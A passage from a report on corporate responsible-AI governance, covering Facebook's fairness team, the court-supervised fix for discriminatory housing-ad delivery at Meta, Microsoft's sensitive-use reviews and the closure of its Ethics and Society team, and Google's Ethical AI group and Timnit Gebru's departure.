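Engineers can then test whether the software applies this cut-off to everyone. If 80% of group A's posts right at the cut-off are bullying, but only 60% of group B's are, the software is removing group B's posts on weaker evidence. Running the formula backwards shows that the software treats a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a missed bullying post for group A, but only 1.5 times as bad for group B. Engineers can measure that gap, but they can't calculate whether four was the right number.

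This division makes a fairness team depend on other people's decisions. Engineers can spend months making a model meet its goal equally well for everyone, even if product leaders never discuss that goal.

Measurement also involves value judgements. Bakalar and colleagues prefer equal cut-offs to equal error rates because they want to minimise the harm from mistakes. In their invented medical example, using the same cut-off for treatment misses 43% of male cancer patients and 22% of female ones. They argue that forcing those rates to match would make at least one group worse off. Someone who cares more about equality than total harm could accept the arithmetic and still reject that argument.

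### What Facebook left out of the team's remit

Hao's main criticism was that the team worked on bias while Facebook's ranking systems, which promoted posts that people were likely to react to, spread misinformation and extreme content. A former news feed manager told her that engineers tested new models on a small share of users and discarded any that reduced engagement too much. But none of the teams working directly on the news feed, adverts or other products had to test for fairness, and pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth.

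A former researcher told Hao that a different group, Facebook's policy department under Joel Kaplan, had much more power. It reviewed how models for detecting misinformation affected conservative users. The researcher said Kaplan's staff once blocked a model for finding medical misinformation because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. The researcher thought the changes they demanded would have made the model useless.

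Under the Responsible AI team's written guidance, if 10% of one party's posts and 5% of the other's were misinformation, a fair model should flag twice as large a share of the first party's posts. As Hao describes it, Kaplan's staff thought a model was unfair if it affected conservatives more than liberals. The Responsible AI team couldn't enforce its guidance, but Kaplan's department could stop a release.

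This part of the story relies on an anonymous former employee, and many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted Fairness Flow. MIT Technology Review corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had used the tool. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such interventions and said news reports had mischaracterised individual cases, but declined to comment on the record about the misinformation models.

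Facebook also told Hao that no single team handled misinformation because it spread the work among teams with the relevant expertise. Hao thought this conflicted with Schroepfer calling a central team "best practice", but a company can have a central team and still leave some problems to others. However, Hao found that Facebook hadn't given any team the job of changing its recommendation systems to limit misinformation.

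Facebook published its account of Fairness Flow three weeks after Hao's article, and VentureBeat read it as a response. Facebook and Hao disagreed about the team's purpose, but both said that product teams could decline to use its tool.

### From a housing complaint to a court order

In 2016 ProPublica reported that advertisers could use Facebook to discriminate, and the company quickly promised a system to catch such adverts. Those complaints were about targeting, in which an advertiser chooses who may see an advert. Discrimination can also occur in delivery, when Facebook's algorithm selects who in that audience sees it. An advertiser may ask Facebook to show an advert for a flat to everyone in a city, but an algorithm that predicts who will click may show it mainly to white men.

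The US housing department investigated Meta and brought a charge against it, and the Justice Department sued in June 2022, alleging that the company's ad delivery system relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, such as race and sex. Meta settled the same day. Reuters (2022) reported that Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum civil penalty. The demand that Meta change its software mattered far more, because the penalty was trivial for a company of its size.

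Meta stopped using one targeting tool for housing adverts and agreed to build a new delivery system. In January 2023, Meta and the U.S. Department of Justice agreed on targets for the company to meet. The department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that a court would oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. According to IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit*, this was the first time a court had supervised how Meta targets and delivers adverts.

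### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta's Variance Reduction System compares the people an advert could have reached with the people who saw it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain the steps:

1. Identify the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days.
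2. Add up all the adverts those people saw in that time, and calculate each group's share. This is the eligible ratio.
3. Start showing the advert and calculate each group's share of its impressions, meaning the number of times it appears. This is the delivery ratio.
4. Calculate the variance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios.
5. Raise or lower the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring the ratios closer together, then measure again.

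Take an advert for a flat that 5,000 men and 5,000 women could see:

| Invented figures | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Adverts of any kind seen in 30 days | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Eligible ratio | 40% | 60% |
| First 1,000 impressions of the flat | 550 | 450 |
| Delivery ratio so far | 55% | 45% |
| Next 2,000 impressions, after adjustment | 700 | 1,300 |
| Delivery ratio over all 3,000 | 41.7% | 58.3% |

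The target share for women is 60%, although they make up half the audience, because they saw more adverts in the previous month. After 1,000 impressions, women's share is 15 percentage points too low and men's is 15 points too high. The variance is half the sum of these two gaps, or 15%. After 3,000 impressions, it falls to 1.7%.

Meta makes the adjustment in the auction that decides which advert a user sees. The auction multiplies the advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will respond, then adds a score for the advert's quality. Suppose an advert for a flat has a bid of $10, a 2% chance of a response and a quality score of 0.05. Its total is 0.25, so it loses to a rival advert worth 0.27. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the total rises to 0.29 and the advert for the flat wins.

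The module that makes these adjustments doesn't receive a person's race or gender. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce that variance. To measure the variance, Meta uses the gender people report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It also adds noise to some figures to protect privacy.

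The settlement did not require every advert to meet the same limit. It set the share of housing adverts that had to stay within each one:

| Size of advert | Gender variance up to 10% | Gender variance up to 5% | Racial variance up to 10% | Racial variance up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 impressions or more | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |
| 300 impressions or more | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |

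Meta could therefore comply even if 19% of its larger housing adverts had a racial variance above 10%.

### What the reviewer checked

Guidehouse, a consultancy, checked whether Meta met the targets. Meta proposed and paid the firm, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. The department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five Guidehouse reports between June 2023 and October 2024. Meta announced in an update to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that Guidehouse had verified that the system met the agreed standards.

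For its first report, Guidehouse calculated the variance for each housing advert itself. In a later report, it said it verified compliance by examining how Meta sampled the eligible audience, estimated race, added up impressions and calculated the results.

But the raw figures came from Meta. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse ran no test adverts and had no direct access to internal data, which limited its ability to detect errors in Meta's reports. The Justice Department said that Meta had to provide any information needed to verify compliance, and that the court could settle disputes about it. Guidehouse may therefore have had a formal right to more data than it routinely received.

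Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of adverts. Each pair was two copies of the same advert with the same $20 budget. They labelled one copy as housing, which switched the system on, and left the other unlabelled. The adverts were for things like hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta can reject real housing adverts that lack the label.

In the 18 pairs used to measure race, the unlabelled adverts all had a variance above 10%. With the system on, all 18 fell below 10%, and 15 fell below 5%. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs, so there was less to correct.

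The researchers had to estimate Meta's eligible ratios by averaging the results of the adverts that used the system. This makes the low variances partly circular, because adverts tend to be close to their own average. But the system clearly changed who saw the hair product advert, and that finding doesn't depend on the estimate. Black users received 60–65% of the advert's impressions without the system and 43–44% with the housing label.

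### What Meta could do and still meet the targets

The formula counts impressions rather than people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the target is an even split between men and women, the variance is zero.

The targets also count an advert with 1,000 impressions the same as one with a million, so Meta could in principle correct the small adverts and leave the largest alone. Using data on nearly 33,000 US political adverts, the researchers calculated that exempting the largest 19% would leave about 79% of all impressions uncorrected. They did not find that Meta had exempted large housing adverts, but they recommended separate targets for small and large campaigns.

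A third problem was that adverts using the system reached 9.8% fewer people on average in the paired tests, and advertisers paid 12% more to reach 1,000 people. In four of six tests of the hair product advert, both groups being compared saw less of it, so the system had reduced the gap partly by reducing everyone's access.

The researchers also tried splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, which suggests that the extra cost came from Meta's design and was avoidable. Advertisers couldn't easily split the budget this way themselves, since they often don't know users' race and the settlement bars them from targeting housing adverts by protected characteristics. Meta would have to do it for them.

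Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which adverts about economic opportunities they want to see, instead of having the platform predict which are relevant. That could help people whom the algorithm has wrongly classified as uninterested, if they knew the setting existed.

### After the agreement's term

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, confirmed in July that Meta still required advertisers to declare certain special categories of advert. An older, undated copy of Meta's rules on the same site lists housing, employment and financial products.

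These labels don't show whether Meta kept the Variance Reduction System running, because they also trigger separate limits on targeting. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but it contains none of the settlement's percentages. If the targets expired on schedule, a challenger would have to show that Meta's ad delivery was unlawful, which is much harder than showing that Meta missed the 81% target.

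### Who decides on new features

In 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products. The move put these specialists closer to the engineers they advised but made them less independent of that group's deadlines.

Meta also had a separate system of privacy and integrity reviews, in which staff looked for risks such as harm to children or the spread of false information. A 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, required privacy reviews. Facebook had named fairness as one of the expectations that guided its Privacy Review.

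Unlike the Responsible AI team, these reviewers could block a launch. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reports that an update could not reach billions of users until risk assessors had approved it. According to internal documents that NPR obtained, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team itself would confirm before launch that it had met those requirements.

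People would still review some projects, including those that raised new risks, but no longer by default. The product team would decide whether to ask for a manual review. If a manager at the job site honestly reported that the new ranking doesn't use gender, she might receive no fairness requirements, and nobody would measure the ratio of 0.7.

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, which covers violent content and falsehoods. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes Meta as saying it had invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme.

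Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers weren't privacy experts and that Meta didn't mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". EPIC, a privacy campaign group, argued that AI could not accurately assess risks that depend on how people use technology. But Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, thought automation could cut duplicated work if people checked it.

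Harbath's point is reasonable for routine updates, and reviewers with fewer forms to read might spend longer on difficult updates. The risk is that a product team decides which updates are difficult when it wants to launch them quickly. An audit could catch mistakes, but perhaps only after users had the feature. Meta was still introducing the system when NPR described it in spring 2025, so we can't tell from its report how many reviews Meta went on to automate or how often product teams asked for a human reviewer.

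Users in the European Union may have kept more protection. Meta announced internally that its Irish headquarters would continue to oversee products and data in the EU, where online platforms face stricter rules.

The privacy agreement and the housing settlement were both binding, but the first required Meta to review its products, while the second required it to achieve a specific result. Meta planned to have software do most of the product reviews. Automation did not weaken the housing settlement, because the Variance Reduction System was itself automated and Guidehouse could compare its output with a numerical target.

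### The same system without a legal target

The voluntary and binding approaches dealt with different problems, so it is hard to judge one against the other by their results. In the housing case, the law already prohibited discrimination, the two sides could agree on an eligible audience for comparison, and Meta could change delivery by adjusting bids and pass some of the cost to advertisers. With misinformation in the news feed, people disagreed about what a fair result would be, and Facebook itself would have lost engagement.

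Still, Meta had known about discrimination in its advertising for years before it built the system. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility but "a question of will." He had an interest in that conclusion. The settlement shows that Meta could reduce this kind of bias once it had to, but not that all such bias can be removed.

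Meta's employment and credit adverts offer a closer comparison. The settlement didn't cover them, but Meta said it would apply the same system to them voluntarily. Imana and colleagues tested this by running the hair product advert under each label, with three different audiences:

| Label on the advert | Share of impressions that went to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
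| Housing | 43–44% |

The voluntary version moved delivery in the same direction, but much less. The researchers estimated that its variance stayed above the 10% limit set for housing adverts. Only housing adverts had agreed numbers and a reviewer who checked them. The law alone doesn't explain the difference, because US law also forbids discrimination in employment and credit.

The test used a single advert, and real vacancies might produce different results. Meta had not promised to meet the housing targets for other kinds of advert, so it hadn't broken a commitment. But a company that read only the announcement might have assumed that its job adverts got the same treatment. Imana and colleagues recommend that Meta publish its targets for these other categories so that outsiders can check whether it meets them.

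## Microsoft: a central office, champions in product groups and a dissolved design team

Microsoft requires its product teams to report sensitive uses of AI to a central office, which can attach conditions to a release. For several years the company also had a smaller team, Ethics and Society, that helped designers think about harm while they were still deciding what to build. Microsoft closed that team in 2023 but kept the central office.

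### Who can require, advise or stop

The office grew out of a committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, and Brad Smith, the company's president, founded it in 2016 to bring together specialists in AI, ethics, law and policy. In the committee's first year, one of its working groups proposed criteria for sensitive uses of AI, and Aether then began reviewing products that met them, according to *Aether Committee*, a history on Horvitz's website.

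In 2019 Aether helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which Natasha Crampton, Aether's former chief counsel, now leads. The Office took over the reviews, and Aether concentrated on advice. Aether's experts still see some products early. They studied pre-release versions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the language model GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release.

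The Office and Aether also wrote the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI. The first version dates from 2019, and Microsoft published the second in 2022. Under the second version, each product team fills in an impact assessment. If its system counts as a sensitive use, the team must tell the Office and "follow any additional requirements" from the review.

Microsoft calls this structure hub and spoke, and the spokes are champions whom managers nominate from engineering and field teams. Champions do this work on top of full-time jobs and are supposed to focus on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing". Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes more senior roles added since the champions programme began in 2020, including a vice president in each group who is accountable for the group's compliance.

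| Who | Formal role |
|---|---|
| Senior Leadership Team | Makes the final decision on the most sensitive and novel cases |
| Responsible AI Council, led by the president and the chief technology officer | Oversees progress every quarter |
| Office of Responsible AI | Sets the rules, runs reviews and adds requirements |
| Aether | Advises leaders, the Office and engineers |
| Vice presidents | Answer for their group's compliance and sit on the Council |
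| Division leads | Run the process within a group |
| Champions | Help colleagues follow the rules and pass on difficult cases |

Unlike a champion, a vice president can tell engineers to fix a problem. A champion who found the gap on the hypothetical job site would therefore do well to report it to the vice president. But the vice president also runs part of the business and may have set the click targets that make the fix unattractive.

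The Office keeps a list of restricted uses, and Microsoft added matching restrictions when the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a newly rewritten Standard, which for the first time covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft deploys. Under those rules, a deployment in a restricted category "cannot proceed".

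### How a sensitive-uses review works

A product team must report a system if its foreseeable use or misuse could:

- cause someone significant physical or psychological injury;
- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to credit, education, employment or health care;
- restrict someone's human rights, such as freedom from discrimination or freedom of assembly.

The job site's ranking would meet the second criterion because it influences who hears about well-paid work. Nobody would first have to show that it treated women unfairly. Specialists at other companies, by contrast, often needed evidence of harm before a product team would talk to them.

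Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* follows a request from a law enforcement agency that wanted a face-recognition system:

1. An employee used a central reporting tool to submit three proposed uses. Police would check drivers' identities at traffic stops, and prisons would use the system to speed up check-in and to verify prisoners' identities as they moved around the building.
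2. The local champion gathered the facts with the Office, the staff who dealt with the customer, and the customer itself. At this stage a champion also looks for guidance from similar past cases.
3. All three uses went to Aether's sensitive-uses working group, which considered cases that needed more expertise.
4. The working group decided on each use separately. It refused to support the traffic stops but allowed a trial version of the system inside the prison.

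The working group thought the technology and its safeguards were too immature for the roadside, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. Microsoft points to research showing that face recognition misidentifies women and members of minorities more often, so they could face a higher risk of wrongful arrest. Inside the prison, the working group wanted people to keep control of the system and wanted Microsoft and the customer to exchange feedback. The customer also had to train its staff, and had to go back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

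The customer accepted the refusal and dropped the traffic stops, so the example doesn't show what happens when someone contests a decision. Microsoft says a difficult case could go from the working group to the full Aether committee and then to the Senior Leadership Team. Aether often gave these executives several options, with the trade-offs of each. The reviewers therefore have something close to sign-off power, but the senior leaders can overrule them.

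The Office now runs the reviews with help from a panel of specialists in subjects such as human rights and privacy. The reviewers often let a product go ahead with conditions. One review covered Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The main worry was that a draft might not match what the radiologist had found. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and blocked drafts from being filed in a patient's record until a radiologist had approved them. By the end of a public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. This suggests the feature is useful, though a tired radiologist can also approve a draft that is wrong.

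A more recent review covered Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and arrange meetings for office workers. Cowork needs the user's permission to send or change anything, though the user can give it in advance. It also does not assess individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics, which limits how managers can use it.

### The facial-analysis features Microsoft withdrew

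In June 2022, when it published the second version of the Standard, Microsoft (2022) announced that it would retire some features of its Azure Face service. These features were meant to infer people's emotions, and attributes such as age and gender, from images of their faces.

The Standard requires a system to be fit for purpose, which means offering a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. Software that reads a frown as anger fails this test if people also frown when concentrating, even if it makes the same number of mistakes about every group. Microsoft could therefore object to the features without deciding how large a gap between groups was acceptable, a question that fairness specialists elsewhere often couldn't answer. The company also said it would carefully examine any system that claimed to infer emotions, whether or not it used faces.

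Microsoft kept face recognition, which identifies people instead of describing them, but offers it only to approved customers, and government agencies must meet strict criteria. The Standard gave Microsoft a reason to treat the two kinds of feature differently. It is harder to say how much the Office influenced the decision, because outside researchers had criticised emotion recognition for years.

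### What the annual figures count

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, almost double the figure of about 1,300 in 2024. It also carried out more than 450 sensitive-use reviews, almost a quarter of the just over 1,900 submissions that the sensitive-uses team has handled since 2019. More than 30% of the recent sensitive-use cases involved agents or similar software that acts for its user, and nearly 30% were systems that Microsoft had built for a particular customer.

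To handle nearly 2,500 reviews a year, or about 48 a week, Microsoft asks employees a few factual questions about a product and automatically sends them the requirements that fit their answers. It has added quality checks to catch releases that were given the wrong requirements. The system's weak point, like that of Meta's automated risk assessments, is that it relies on what the product team reports.

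Some central staff test products directly. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of product teams, attacks AI systems to find out how they fail. It ran 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. Even the 2025 figure is roughly one operation for every 25 generative AI reviews, so most products have to rely on their own team's testing or on automated checks.

All these figures measure how much reviewing Microsoft does, but not how many reviews changed a product or how often product teams rejected or weakened the advice. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy some applications, and *Aether Committee* also mentions customer projects that Microsoft refused or limited. So reviewers do sometimes stop projects, but the number of reviews doesn't show how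 often.

The case studies are more informative about what changes, although Microsoft chose them and they mostly describe teams that cooperated. In one, the company tested whether a version of its Phi-4 model transcribed speech equally well for people of different genders and ages, and found very small differences. Testers also found that the model inferred things such as a speaker's personality or country of origin in 27% of test prompts. Adding an instruction not to do this cut the rate to 0.4%. The change took very little effort, but a developer who used the model without the instruction would presumably lose most of the protection.

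In another case, a Microsoft team testing an image generator noticed that it might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for example when asked for people on a trampoline. The team made its filters stricter, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures. Few colleagues would argue against protecting children, so the case is weak evidence of what a team would give up for a less popular cause.

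### The team that worked with designers

Ethics and Society was separate from the Office. *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad* places it in Cognition, a part of the company that researches and builds AI services. 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team* reports that the team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven, and Microsoft moved most of the others to different jobs.

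John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, assured the remaining members that the team was "evolving", not disappearing. Five months later, on 6 March 2023, they reportedly learned in a Zoom meeting that Microsoft was closing the team. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs at the time.

Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the original account of the closure, suggests that the rush to release new products played a part. Montgomery had told the team that chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, who also co-led the Responsible AI Council, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Team members said executives had lost interest in the team's long-term thinking as Microsoft tried to release AI tools faster than its rivals, according to an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource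 Centre. Most of this comes from people who had lost their team or their jobs. Montgomery's remark is stronger evidence because he was a manager explaining the reorganisation to the people it affected, but it doesn't prove that speed was the reason for the final closure.

The team's best-known warning concerned Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn written descriptions into pictures. In a 2022 memo about the risks to Microsoft's brand, the team warned that anyone could use the tool to imitate an artist's style, which might threaten artists' livelihoods, and suggested blocking requests that named living artists. Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries that October. Employees told Platformer that the company had not adopted the safeguards they proposed, and Gizmodo described the memo as partially ignored. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to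 address the memo's concerns.

Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made changes other than the ones the team wanted. Either way, the team's feedback was only advisory. The memo had presented the problem as a danger to the brand, the kind of argument that specialists at other companies found more persuasive than an appeal to ethics, but this apparently didn't outweigh the hurry to release products based on OpenAI's models.

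### Microsoft's answer

When the closure became public, Microsoft praised the team's "trailblazing work" and said that its product teams were now accountable for responsible AI, in a statement quoted in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023). Two months later, Crampton gave a fuller explanation in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that the company had put more money into the team that ran its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use models such as GPT-4. It had also moved former members of Ethics and Society into user research and design teams before closing what remained of the group, which affected seven people.

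Crampton wrote that nearly 350 people at Microsoft were working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. The other 220 or so did this work as a core part of a wider job. The number had grown since 2017, although Crampton gave no earlier figure.

These numbers make it unlikely that Microsoft was doing less responsible-AI work overall after it closed a team of seven, but they are weaker evidence that it had replaced what the team did. The 350 included people in policy, research and sales, and a salesperson who screens customers' requests isn't a substitute for someone who works alongside designers. The former members who moved to design teams were better placed to continue that work. Like the specialists whom Meta moved to its generative AI group, they may have ended up closer to products but less independent, and they lost a group of colleagues who would back them in an argument.

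### Whether rules can replace specialists beside designers

Ethics and Society could not have covered the whole company. Thirty people each working 230 days a year have 6,900 working days between them, or less than three days for each of 2,500 releases. A team of seven would have about five hours per release. A rule, by contrast, can apply to every release. Microsoft's central review can also set conditions that product teams have to follow, a power the design specialists apparently lacked.

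But somebody has to work out what a rule means for a particular product. One former member of Ethics and Society told Platformer that people would read the Office's principles and not know how they applied, so the team's job was to show them how. This fits with the engineers in Nahar and colleagues' study who thought responsible AI had nothing to do with their work. Champions are supposed to help with this, but some may know little about design.

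Rules also work best for harms that somebody has already thought of. Bing Image Creator's ability to imitate living painters doesn't clearly meet any of the three criteria for a sensitive use. A reviewer could argue that it affects a painter's life opportunities, but would have to think of that argument first. Ethics and Society identified the harm by testing what an early version of the tool could do and asking who might lose from it.

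Microsoft seems to recognise this limit. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to advise teams on capabilities that its formal policies might not yet cover, such as AI agents that operate a computer. The programme fills part of the gap that Ethics and Society left, but it is still a central service and concentrates on new technology. Many harmful design decisions, such as a job site's choice to rank vacancies by predicted clicks, involve no new technology.

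The timing of a review also affects what it can change. A review shortly before release can add an approval step, like the ones in Smart Impression and Copilot Cowork. A specialist at the job site's first design meeting could have asked whether the site should rank jobs by predicted clicks at all.

Central specialists sometimes get involved that early. The team behind Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions using people's own health records, brought in Microsoft's responsible-AI, disability and accessibility teams near the start. More than 250 clinicians also helped test it. Copilot Health was a prominent product in an obviously sensitive field, and probably few of the other 2,500 releases received as much attention.

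## Google: how changes of reporting line affected the reviewing teams

At different times Google has put responsible-AI teams in its research division, its compliance office, the laboratory that builds its AI models and the department that runs its lobbying. These moves affected how much a team could see and which executives could overrule it. Google also changed some teams' size, leaders and tasks, so differences after a move may have other causes.

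### The Ethical AI group

Margaret Mitchell joined Google from Microsoft in 2016 and began looking for ways to make Google's development methods fairer. In 2017 two colleagues with the same interest asked Mitchell to manage them, which started the Ethical AI group, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Timnit Gebru, known for research showing that some facial-recognition products worked badly on darker skin, became co-lead in September 2018. The group belonged to Google's research division. Samy Bengio managed it along with other research groups, and Jeff Dean led the division.

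The group published research and advised the rest of Google on its technology. Members told Bloomberg that the company followed some of their suggestions and rejected or resisted several others. Mitchell, for instance, asked colleagues to call some software "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition", because the new term was more accurate and governments might soon regulate facial recognition. Colleagues took the request seriously only after the group brought in people two levels more senior. Changing a term takes very little work, so effort doesn't explain the resistance.

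Working in research didn't guarantee easy access to products either. In the spring of 2020 Gebru wanted to study data that Waymo, a self-driving car company with the same parent as Google, had already made public. Her questions were whether Waymo's technology detected pedestrians equally well whatever their skin tone, and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes. Google's lawyers asked the researchers to speak to Waymo first. Waymo employees asked why the group was interested in skin colour and what it would do with the results, and the meetings went on for months before the work could proceed. Waymo said it wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate". An academic outside Google could have started on the same data without these meetings.

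The group could influence Google by publishing papers, as long as the company allowed it, which a specialist inside a product team usually can't do. Gebru said that when members couldn't change things internally, they sometimes published a paper, which attracted attention outside Google and then led to changes inside.

### Two accounts of Gebru's departure

In November 2020, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in research, told Gebru to retract a paper she had submitted to a conference or remove the names of its Google authors. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, surveyed the risks of large language models, including the risk that they repeat prejudice from the websites used to train them. It referred throughout to BERT, a Google model behind many US search results.

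Gebru refused by email to retract the paper. She set out conditions and wrote that if Google could not meet them, she would find a suitable final day at the company. On 2 December Kacholia replied that Google could not meet them and was accepting her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her, which Google disputes.

Dean wrote in a memo that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including work on reducing bias in language models, and that its authors had not given Google the usual time to approve it. The authors said they had shown it to colleagues at Google and outside experts. Several researchers said Google didn't enforce its approval deadline evenly at the time.

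Any academic reviewer might make Dean's first criticism, and a company can reasonably check research that carries its name. But academic reviewers don't normally employ the author or develop the technology the paper discusses. Managers in Google's research division did both, so outsiders had no good way to tell whether the managers were protecting the quality of the company's research or the reputation of its language models.

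The paper may not have been the only cause of the break. Gebru and Mitchell had complained for two years to Dean and other managers about harassment and discrimination in the division. Google told Bloomberg that many accounts of these events were inaccurate and that it investigated every allegation.

The dispute that led to Gebru's departure was about publication, not a product launch. The Ethical AI team had no documented power to block a language model's release, and nobody reports that Gebru tried to. Her departure shows that managers could prevent the team from publishing, which was its main alternative to persuading product teams. Twitter, by contrast, published its fairness team's awkward findings about political content.

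### A new manager under the same executive

Two weeks after Gebru left, a group of Google's AI researchers demanded new policies and leaders. In January 2021 the company locked Mitchell out of its network and later dismissed her. In February it put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI. *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) reports that Croak took over Ethical AI and fairness staff working on computer vision, language and fairness products. Kacholia no longer oversaw them.

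Croak reported to Dean. Google had therefore removed one manager involved in the dispute from the reporting line, but had kept Dean, who had publicly defended the outcome. Centralising the teams may have helped them share methods and given them a more senior advocate, but it did not make them independent of the division whose work they criticised. Bengio, whom members of Ethical AI regarded as an ally, resigned in April.

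Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* says that "after a prominent researcher left", the company also made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, and appointed human resources specialists to review some sensitive departures. Consistent rules make an arbitrary refusal easier to recognise, but the employer still decides which criticisms its own staff may publish.

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and give the team more money, but gave no deadline. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) found that some former members had seen little progress. A Google spokesman had told Bloomberg in 2021 that "hundreds of people" already worked on responsible AI. He was presumably using a broader definition than Croak, so it is hard to tell from such figures whether any particular team grew.

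### Reviews under the AI Principles

A different team, Responsible Innovation, reviewed Google's projects. In 2018 Google published its AI Principles, a set of ethical commitments, and Jen Gennai, who helped write them, founded the team to apply them. Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation* describes a group with expertise in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice that worked with product and engineering teams.

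Kent Walker, then Google's senior vice president of global affairs, described the review process in a 2018 blog post, which WinBuzzer summarised. It had three levels:

1. Responsible Innovation ran the process from day to day and made the first assessment.
2. Senior experts from across the company advised on questions that needed specialist knowledge.
3. A council of senior executives decided the hardest cases, including those that affected several products.

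Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* describes a review that product teams "can request" and that could end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal. Those outcomes resemble sign-off, but "can request" suggests something closer to advice on request. Microsoft, by comparison, requires its teams to report sensitive uses to a central office.

Responsible Innovation's power therefore depended on whether other launch rules sent risky products to it, and on what happened to a product team that ignored its refusal. Google's description doesn't settle either point. When a case reached the executive council, Responsible Innovation could again only advise.

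#### What the reviews changed

By the end of 2018 Google had completed 100 reviews, and Walker wrote that most of the projects fitted the principles. One review changed research on visual speech recognition, which is software that reads lips. The technology could help people with hearing or speech difficulties, but also people who want to eavesdrop from a distance. Google kept the research and set out both its benefits and the model's limits, which made abuse less likely. Walker also wrote that Google had decided not to offer a general facial-recognition service until it had worked through the technical and policy questions.

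Reuters reported in 2021 that, in a later case, Google's cloud business had turned down a financial firm that wanted to use AI to help decide whom to lend to. After weeks of discussion, people at Google had concluded that the system could perpetuate racial and gender bias. The cloud business had its own ethics committees, so the decision can't be credited to Responsible Innovation alone.

These cases show that Google's reviewers could narrow, delay or stop a project. However, they all concerned research or services that Google had not yet begun to sell. A company that turns down a new customer loses some revenue, but its engineers don't have to change a system that already serves millions of people and earns money. None of the cases shows whether the reviewers could have made the team behind an established product accept fewer clicks in return for fairer results.

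#### Compliance, then Trust and Safety

In 2022 Google expanded Responsible Innovation and moved it into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the reason as "more centralized governance". An obvious advantage of the move was that product teams are used to treating compliance as compulsory, much as the recommender-system engineers treated a refusal from their legal team. The risk was that the team might end up protecting the company more than the people who use its products, a concern one specialist in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues raised after a similar move.

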